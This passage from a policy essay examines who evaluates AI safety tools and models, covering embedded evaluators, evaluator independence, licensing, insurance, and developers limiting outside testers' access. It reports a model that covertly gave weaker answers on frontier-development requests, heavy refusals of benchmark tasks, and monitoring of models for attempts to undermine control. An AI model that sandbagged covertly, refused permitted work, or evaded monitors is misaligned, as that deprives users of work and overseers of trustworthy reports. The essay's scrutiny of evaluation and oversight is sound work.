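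Customers also have a reason to use more than one detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors by a probe and a text-reading model were more independent of each other than errors by two text-reading models. Combining the probe with a text-reading model stopped more attacks than combining two text-reading models, and it cost less. Anthropic built all of these detectors and trained them on similar data. An outside firm's detector might make errors that are even more independent, though the researchers did not test this.

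The advantage of internal access also varies with the task. Anthropic and Google built their probes to detect dangerous misuse, which looks much the same across customers. To enforce an online shop's refund policy, a guardrail needs the shop's rules and the details of the order. Ordinary software can often do this without access to the model's internals.

OpenAI has completed its purchase of Promptfoo, which now describes itself as part of OpenAI. OpenAI said the purchase would help businesses find problems earlier and keep records of their testing for oversight, because Promptfoo's tests would be built into Frontier. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that their 23-person company would gain access to OpenAI's research on models and on how they run. That access could improve Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI's models, but it doesn't give similar help with testing Claude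 or Gemini.

### Whether reputation keeps developers honest

A developer that sells a faulty safety tool risks losing customers for its models too, so it has more at stake than a small specialist. A guardrail firm that is about to run out of money has little reputation left to protect. Large developers also expect to keep selling to the same businesses for years, which makes a single flattering test result less tempting.

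Reputation limits abuse, however, only if customers discover the fault and blame the right company. If an agent leaks an address, the shop may blame its own instructions or the employee who set up the agent. When separate companies supply the model and the guardrail, each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, but a company that supplies both does not. It may also hold most of the technical records needed to establish what happened.

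The reputational penalty is even weaker if a fault comes to light after a year, because the developer may already have replaced the model and can say that the new one is better. Developers also lose fewer customers over a fault that all the leading models share, because there is no safer alternative. Reputation therefore protects customers best against obvious failures in one company's product, and less well against tests that omit the hardest cases without disclosure.

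### Whether rival models do the job instead

ICLE argues that leadership in AI changes too quickly for any company to abuse it for long. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% between April 2024 and March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. Meta AI had less than 1% that month even though Meta had placed it inside WhatsApp, which suggests that being the default does not guarantee success.

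Those figures are for products whose quality people can judge for themselves, which is harder with a guardrail. Companies have also shifted their spending on models quickly between developers, which limits how badly any developer can treat its customers but doesn't necessarily help independent toolmakers.

Barnett argues that bundling is unlikely to shut out competitors, because other large companies can bundle too. This may be true of competition between developers, who would still compete fiercely for customers if they all included a safety tool with their models. But independent toolmakers could then lose business to every developer.

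Barnett would reply that competition law should protect competition, not particular competitors. That is a good answer for most products, because customers lose little when one supplier replaces another of the same quality. But independence is part of the quality of testing. A bank that wants an outside opinion on Claude cannot get one from Anthropic, however good Anthropic's test is, and an opinion from OpenAI would come from Anthropic's competitor.

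Switching is also harder than a choice of several models suggests. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 59% of agents used more than one model, but using different models for different tasks does not mean that a business can easily replace any of them. The interviews showed that instructions and tests become tied to the behaviour of a particular model, and some teams kept old models running because a newer one would break their agent.

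### Whether customers can check for themselves

Customers have an advantage over outside testers because they see how an agent performs on their own work. A developer cannot hide a string of wrongly cancelled orders from the shop that has to refund them. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the agents in their survey depended mainly on people to check the results. Three-quarters of the teams they interviewed used no formal set of test questions and relied instead on methods such as expert feedback or comparing two versions with real users.

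These checks catch common mistakes better than rare ones. Suppose a guardrail lets through one serious leak in every 10,000 requests. An employee who reviews 200 requests has only about a 2% chance of seeing a leak. The employee would have to review about 30,000 for a 95% chance, while an attacker can keep trying until something works.

Many businesses also do little systematic testing. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products and 19 had developers do the testing as a side task. The sample is small, but the findings support OpenAI's case for building tests into its platform. The same companies would also struggle to notice if the built-in tests were too easy.

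A supplier that serves hundreds of businesses can find rare failures by pooling data from all of them. Developers can do this, and so can independent toolmakers with enough customers. Independent toolmakers have more reason than developers to tell customers when the model is at fault.

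## The view that who pays and chooses the evaluator matters more than who owns the tool

An independent toolmaker is free to blame the model because its customers are the businesses that use the model. But when a developer hires an outside firm to evaluate its model, the developer is the customer. According to a third view, that firm isn't independent if the developer selects it, pays it or controls what it publishes, even if the firm has no model or safety tool of its own to promote.

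The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* applies this view to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by government to check AI developers against safety standards. It argues that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs, giving them a financial reason to lower their standards. Supporters of IVOs expect them to set better standards than legislators could, because IVOs are closer to the technology and compete with one another.

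### How an outside evaluator can lose its independence

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer. A critical report would reduce the evaluator's chance of being rehired next year from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of $400,000. If the evaluator is lenient instead, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and it loses $4 million of business from other clients, an expected loss of $200,000. Leniency therefore leaves the evaluator $200,000 better off on average.

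Banning fees that depend on the result would not change this, since the developer can pay the full fee and hire someone else the next year. An unpaid evaluator can face a similar problem, because it still needs the developer's permission to do another evaluation.

The argument applies less directly to tools that businesses buy for themselves. The online shop chooses and pays for its own guardrail, whoever makes it. If a bank chooses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, changing who pays would not remove OpenAI's interest in the result.

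### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with privileged access. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

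Anthropic will fund the evaluator's work directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Pooled funding would leave another conflict in place. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had also announced a joint business group with Accenture, with a practice dedicated to Claude and training on it for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture's own evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, Accenture would lose some of the value of that investment, no matter who paid for the evaluation.

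Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month after the Accenture deal, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet that standard and still profit from businesses' confidence in Claude. But its consulting work shows it how companies use AI, which Anthropic gives as a reason for choosing it.

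### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people who knew about the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company should not edit evaluators' main findings before publication. OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days after Amodei.

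The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators working inside one developer would take its secrets to another. The negotiators discussed having the developers' employees watch the evaluators, and banning evaluators from working at two developers at once. The ban would protect secrets but make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have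 progressed by 8 October.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

An evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions may not be free to publish the evidence for them. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. When readers can't see much of the evidence, they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they have more reason to ask whether the evaluator is independent.

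OpenAI started its own pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

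OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but also calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can therefore tell readers how much the evaluation left out, although the agreement gives it no extra access.

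### The evaluators' own ties to the industry

Apollo, METR and similar organisations could have conflicts even if no developer paid them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He argues that many of the members belong to one network, in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust an environmental evaluator with the same ties to BP and Shell.

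The Forum wrote in an open letter on embedded evaluation that developers should use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under its AEF-1 standard, which includes a checklist for evaluators, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People who hold shares directly in the company, or whose immediate family does, should not take part in evaluating it. Under its own policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

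*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1. The employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR could correctly answer "No" on the checklist even though one member of the team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prohibit a rival developer from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, before Goodfire agreed to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

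Some of this criticism also shows disclosure working, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own published disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. The network of funders and former colleagues is evidence of possible bias, but does not by itself show that any evaluator softened a report. METR has also criticised a developer it relies on for access. Five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR published a review that broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of misaligned models but called the company's report far from adequate for ruling that risk out.

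Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for developers as employees or contractors. A strict rule barring anyone who did so in the past four years might exclude much of the field, while a rule requiring them to disclose that work would keep them available.

### Separating the choice of evaluator from the payment

In the earlier example, the evaluator was lenient because the developer could decline to hire it again. If a third party assigned the work without considering whether previous reports had pleased the developer, a critical report would no longer cost the evaluator $400,000. A lenient report would still have an expected cost of $200,000 and would bring no benefit.

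Pooled funding alone would not have this effect. If developers paid into a common fund but each still picked its own evaluator, a critical report would still put the evaluator's contract at risk. Having a third party assign the evaluator could work even if the developer paid the evaluator directly, as long as the developer could not refuse or reduce the fee. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm and require the firm to pay, though in other cases the firm appoints the reviewer itself.

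Pooling funds also prevents a developer from delaying payment during a dispute, and the pool can pay for repeat tests that no developer would commission. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them, so it cannot show how much either would achieve alone.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two. Developers would pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a fund with its own administrator. For each job, each qualified IVO would submit a plan stating what it would test, how, and what evidence it needed. An allocation committee would reject inadequate plans, then compare the prices of the rest. It could also rotate work among the qualified bidders. The developer could object to an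 evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

The fund would pay at fixed stages, such as when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. It would not pay extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since a bonus for faults might encourage evaluators to exaggerate. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither developers nor the original evaluator could block. If a developer withheld information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer would gain less from restricting access.

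Kalkar and colleagues take part of this design from American accounting regulation, which requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors. That is a precedent for collecting the money, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Another of their examples is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove content from its platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a particular decision, but the board still relies on Meta for more money once that runs out.

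The proposal would need several institutions that do not exist yet, and the shortage of qualified evaluators could leave the committee few to choose from. Two of the paper's authors also have an interest in the proposal, because they run a project that supplies shared testing methods and the fund would give grants for that kind of work.

### What the laws and bills require

A licence discourages leniency by raising the penalty for being caught. In the same example, suppose an evaluator caught being lenient would also lose its licence, and with it another $6 million in future profit. The expected cost of leniency would rise from $200,000 to $500,000, more than the $400,000 it saves. But this works only if the chance of exposure is above 4%, so the licensing body has to check the evaluators' work. Assigning evaluators removes the incentive to be lenient even when the chance of exposure is low.

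American legislators have mostly relied on licensing or similar approval. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would have required the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. AI Frontiers explains that developers would typically select and pay the IVO. The bill's earlier discussion draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, leaving them with less to lose from a careless report.

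Illinois has gone further than other states by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The law, SB 315, requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that it names no body to designate them. Developers will therefore probably choose their own auditors. Depending on how strictly "financially independent" is read, it might rule out an auditor that earns much of its income from one developer, or it might exclude only shareholders.

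Under Connecticut's voluntary pilot, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely. Here too, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO. A company that wants the legal benefit could look for the most lenient approved IVO, although the state limits how lenient an IVO can be by setting the standards and deciding which IVOs to approve.

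California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers lists it as failed. An earlier version would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire one, so a developer that wants an audit can choose its own auditor.

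The law expressly lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO is free from the company's control and has no operational or management dependence on it. The agency can consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend an IVO's designation, and IVOs must report relevant funding changes each year. These rules address payment for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO next time.

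SB 813 also does not expressly ban an IVO from selling other services to the companies it assesses, though Kalkar and colleagues recommend such a ban. The agency could still treat these sales as a conflict when it writes its criteria. The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

### Making an insurer bear the loss

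AI Frontiers would replace this system with compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 billion. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If a lenient test led it to estimate the chance at 0.5%, it might charge only $5 million and lose an average of $5 million a year. The insurer therefore wants an accurate test, and the developer can lower its premium by reducing the risk.

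An insurer may also consider benefits that an individual customer ignores. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street has good reason to. Similarly, an insurer that covered several developers could gain by paying for safety research that all of them used.

These incentives are weaker when disasters are rare. With a 1% annual risk, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an accident, so an insurer that charges too little could look successful for a long time. An insurer with only $200 million to lose would expect to lose an average of $2 million a year, so it could profitably accept the $5 million premium. Catastrophe bonds are one solution to this second problem. Investors put up the money in advance, a separate legal entity holds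 it as collateral, and the investors lose it if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of such cover for a licence.

Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory insurance programme for developers that train models using more than a certain amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run, and some of the money would support safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This fee would be easier to calculate than one based on safety tests, but if it depended only on compute, a developer would get no discount for making a model of the same size safer.

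Private insurers may not want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' claims about their safeguards.

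A law requiring insurance would therefore also have to give insurers the right to inspect the models, and developers could raise the same objections about trade secrets. An insurer would also have little reason to publish what it found, so a shop choosing between two models might learn nothing from the inspection unless the law required insurers to disclose the premium or the results.

### Governments as evaluators

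A government agency could choose the evaluators or test the models itself, and it would not depend on developers for business. But its officials might have their own reasons to want a particular result. They might play down the faults of a model the government uses, or exaggerate the faults of one whose developer has criticised the government.

The United States already has a federal testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Department of Commerce. The White House's influence over it became an issue in November, when the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An informal reporting line gives political staff a chance to learn of an unwelcome finding early and press for changes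 that would leave little public record, though it does not show that anyone changed a test result.

Licensing private evaluators would not avoid this problem if the licensing body faced the same pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Department of Commerce would have overseen the licences, so an administration could have influenced who was allowed to evaluate models even if it never saw a report. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs could be outside government, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. Such a body would need funding that neither the developers nor the administration could withdraw, and members whom neither could easily replace.

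## Whether developers can disadvantage independent safety tools, and whether they have

Even an evaluator with secure funding needs access to the model, and the developer controls that access. Developers have used this control against rival developers and a coding startup. There is no documented case of a frontier developer shutting out an independent safety tool for competitive reasons. But some ordinary features of developers' services already make outside testing harder, and some forms of exclusion would leave little public evidence.

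### Refusing access

The best-documented refusal of access involves Windsurf, whose coding assistant used Claude by default. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. On 5 May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the startup's direct access to Claude models. Ramzanali and Rajan write that some frustrated users left for competing assistants.

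An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said more plainly that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan say Anthropic had a further incentive because its own assistant, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025 Windsurf was offering Anthropic's models again. Their return fits Kaplan's explanation better than the idea that Anthropic planned to remove a competitor, because Windsurf still competed with Claude Code under its new owner.

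In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. Brookings recounts that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This exception protected safety testing in principle, but it let Anthropic decide which of OpenAI's tests qualified.

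Anthropic imposed two further limits in January 2026. It blocked xAI, another model developer, from using Claude through Cursor, an independent coding assistant. VentureBeat reported that it was also acting against outside programs that used Claude without authorisation, some of which falsely identified themselves as Claude Code to get its subscription terms. A developer has a plausible commercial reason to stop this, since a flat subscription can cost less than paying for each token. Promptfoo, now owned by OpenAI, can nevertheless run its tests through a subscriber's Claude Code login, according to *Anthropic*, its November 2026 guide to testing Claude. It is unclear whether Anthropic has approved this.

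If Anthropic gave a testing firm five days' notice, as it gave Windsurf, the firm would have to stop testing Claude within a week. The firm most at risk of losing access would probably be one that red-teams models for a rival of Anthropic and uses Claude to write the attacks, because Anthropic has already blocked a rival that used Claude through another company's product.

Refusing access is the easiest form of exclusion to detect, because the toolmaker knows that its account has stopped working, though it may not learn why. A developer may cut off a rival's tool because of capacity shortages, security concerns or reluctance to help a competitor train models, rather than to exclude it.

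Developers still generally appear to let outside testing tools work with their models. Promptfoo supports Anthropic's newest models. Inspect, an evaluation program from the British government's AI Security Institute, works with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to the institute's *Model Providers*. Some features require the customer's organisation to complete OpenAI's verification process.

### Contract terms and account bans

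Anthropic's ban on building competing products exempts anything the company expressly approves. A toolmaker can ask for permission, but it would have to reveal its plans to a possible competitor.

OpenAI's narrower ban, on using its models' output to develop competing models, could also affect safety tools. A guardrail firm might ask an OpenAI model to label thousands of messages as harmful or harmless, then train a small detector on the labels. If OpenAI treated that detector as a competitor to its own moderation model, the firm would be breaking the rule. The rule has a legitimate purpose, as it is meant to prevent rivals from cheaply copying much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

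These terms are public, but their effects are harder to observe. A startup that abandons a product because a lawyer warned it about the clause leaves no record that it was excluded.

Testers can also break developers' rules by doing their job. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Their policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action, and companies had suspended some researchers who reported flaws.

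In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some such protection through company promises and US Department of Justice policy. A commercial testing firm needs this protection more than an academic, because suspending one of the firm's accounts can interrupt all its customers' work.

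Developers may be reluctant for safety reasons rather than self-interest, since someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher and may send the same prompts a researcher would.

The changes since then have mostly helped testers whom the developers approve. Anthropic has offered free API credits for safety research and runs verification programmes for access to its restricted Mythos models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted embedded evaluators. None of these arrangements protects a researcher who tests a public model without asking permission.

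Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, still list lost access and legal threats among the risks to evaluators, but they rely on research from 2024. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and judged that free credits give evaluators only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. Groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent.

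### Price, speed and quality

A developer can raise a rival toolmaker's costs most visibly through the price of model access. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a test with 50,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and answers averaging 1,000 tokens costs about $2,200. Anthropic's own testers need only cover the cost of running the model. If Anthropic charged one toolmaker ten times the list price, the toolmaker could prove it with an invoice. A private discount for a favoured firm would be harder to detect.

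Anthropic also charges for some requests that it refuses to answer. A refusal before any output is normally free, but not if the request concerned biological harm, the development of competing models, or Claude's internal reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Red-teaming tools also make such attempts, to test models. The charge is small, at $40 for 10,000 refused prompts of 500 tokens.

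The refusals themselves are a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to measure what the model can do. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The system handed those tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the response. A tester who missed that entry would have credited Opus's work to Fable. The evaluators reported results both with and without the affected tasks.

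These refusals were not aimed at testers, since ordinary customers got them too. A test that includes the refusals is accurate for a shop that uses Fable 5, because the shop buys the model with its safeguards. The test is less useful for learning what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Anthropic offers a version without these filters, Mythos 5, only to customers it approves.

The same release showed that a developer can weaken its service without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page report on the model, that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the software that trains a large model. Users saw a notice when the system switched models for cybersecurity and biology requests, but Fortune (2026) reported that they would get worse answers on frontier development without one. Anthropic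 estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It added that its terms already banned developing competing models, and that enforcing the rule through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was particularly worried about Chinese rivals. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible and pass flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8, according to Willison.

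This did not target safety tools, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the same filter, so a firm training its own detector could trigger it too. Customers learned of the hidden limits only because Anthropic published them. At a rate of 0.03%, a customer would have to send about 10,000 ordinary requests to have a 95% chance of getting even one weakened answer, and would then have to recognise it.

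Deliberate discrimination against one toolmaker should be easier to catch. The toolmaker could send the same prompts at the same times from its own account and an ordinary customer's, then compare speed, errors and answers. If the developer had reduced the share of correct answers on the toolmaker's account from 90% to 85%, sending about 680 prompts from each account would give the toolmaker an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison fails if the developer recognises the prompts and weakens the answers on both accounts. It also can't distinguish deliberate discrimination from a capacity problem that affects only some customers.

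### Reasoning and internal signals

An outside monitor has much less access to Claude than Anthropic does. The customer's software records the prompts, answers and actions, but Anthropic never gives API users Claude's raw chain of thought. They can get a summary, which many models leave out unless the customer asks for it. A different model writes the summary, according to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, so an outside monitor can check suspicious reasoning only if that model includes it.

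In the online shop, for example, a monitor would show the support agent cancelling order 4172. The agent's raw reasoning might show that it noticed the customer had asked about order 4127 and went ahead anyway, but a summary could reduce this to "checked the order and cancelled it". With the raw text, the shop would know that the agent had used poor judgement and not just misread the order number.

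Outsiders have also lost access to Claude's reasoning over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to everyone. Claude 4 returned summaries instead, though customers who needed the full version could ask Anthropic's sales team. Now, asking Claude to write out its reasoning in an answer can trigger a refusal. Customers may still ask for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a list of actions taken.

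OpenAI has also withheld raw reasoning from customers. The reasoning from its earlier o1 and o3 models stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the customer's software sent back only a reference to the previous response, according to LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*. Some outside evaluators have seen more under special agreements. Google's Gemini API offered summaries of reasoning in 2025. Google can also use probes to read Gemini's activations, which API customers do not receive.

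Testers have lost some controls too. They often write the first words of a model's answer to see whether it continues with something harmful, but Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject this. The newest ones also reject temperature settings, which testers lower to make answers less random and results easier to repeat. On Fable 5.2, a tester who returns Claude's reasoning blocks in a long conversation cannot edit the earlier messages. Customers must also accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5.2, so testers have to leave any secret questions with the company they are testing.

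Each restriction has a possible defence. Attackers can also use the ability to write the start of an answer, stored conversations help a developer investigate misuse, and rivals could train their own models on raw reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which describes Claude on Amazon's cloud, says the reasoning is summarised to prevent misuse.

A developer that withholds its models' reasoning from every customer gives its own testers an advantage, but this is not self-preferencing. It would be if, for instance, the monitor built into OpenAI's Frontier platform read raw reasoning while Splunk's monitor got only a summary. A customer running both could check for this by looking for Frontier alerts that quote or depend on text missing from the exported trace. This would not catch every case, because a monitor can use information without displaying it.

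### Bundling, defaults and investments

A developer can take customers from an independent toolmaker by offering a free or preinstalled alternative, even if the toolmaker keeps full technical access. Prices and default settings are usually public, so the practice is easy to observe, but its effect is harder to see. A business that leaves Google's Model Armor switched on may have compared it with three specialist tools or may never have heard of any. The best evidence would come from a change in the default. If many customers abandoned a tool when they had to switch it on themselves, its earlier popularity owed little to quality.

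As with built-in tests, developers have a legitimate reason to bundle safety tools with their models, which is that many businesses would otherwise have none. Customers lose more from bundling when they cannot remove the developer's tool, or when adding another one means giving up a discount on the model.

An investment can create a similar incentive even without bundling. OpenAI's startup fund invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models among others. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal startups, and that no current law prevents it from doing so. A developer that invested in a guardrail startup would have the same conflict of interest.

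### Promptfoo since the purchase

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo allows a more direct test, because both sides made specific promises and much of the evidence is public. In March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep Promptfoo open source, continue serving its customers, and support models from many companies. OpenAI said it would continue building the open-source project.

Promptfoo's licence has not changed. In April its code repository still carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the software, and still advertised comparisons between GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks software packages, recorded a new release under the same licence on 28 May. Development also continued. The repository's history contained 8,187 sets of changes in April, and a public copy showed 8,699 by August.

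Promptfoo has also continued to support rivals' models since OpenAI bought it. Before the purchase, Promptfoo (2025) added support for Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day Anthropic released it. By 21 November 2026, its documentation covered Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, and gave detailed advice on the model's settings. Evidently, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, its main competitor, has stopped the tool from testing Anthropic's newest model.

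Promptfoo's defaults favour OpenAI, though customers can change them. If a customer has given Promptfoo access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, an OpenAI model scores the answers by default. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* also listed GPT-5 in July as the default model for writing attacks. TinyFish noted at the time of the deal that GPT-5 was already the default grader for red-teaming, so OpenAI did not introduce this preference.

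The open licence also covers less of the product than it appears to. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* explains that some tests, including those for bias and for medical and financial risks, need attacks generated on Promptfoo's own servers. Anyone who copied the code to start an independent version would have to rebuild that service. Promptfoo limits usage even for customers who run the other models on their own machines, to share capacity fairly, it says. Large customers can buy a version that runs entirely on their premises. TinyFish adds that the project's 248 contributors would not come with a copy of the code, and that OpenAI had announced no formal barrier between the open-source project and its commercial platform.

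OpenAI's closure of its older product, Evals, has made some customers less dependent on OpenAI. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo stores tests in a file that customers can keep with their own code. Customers who follow OpenAI's guide to switching do, however, have to recreate their old tests by hand.

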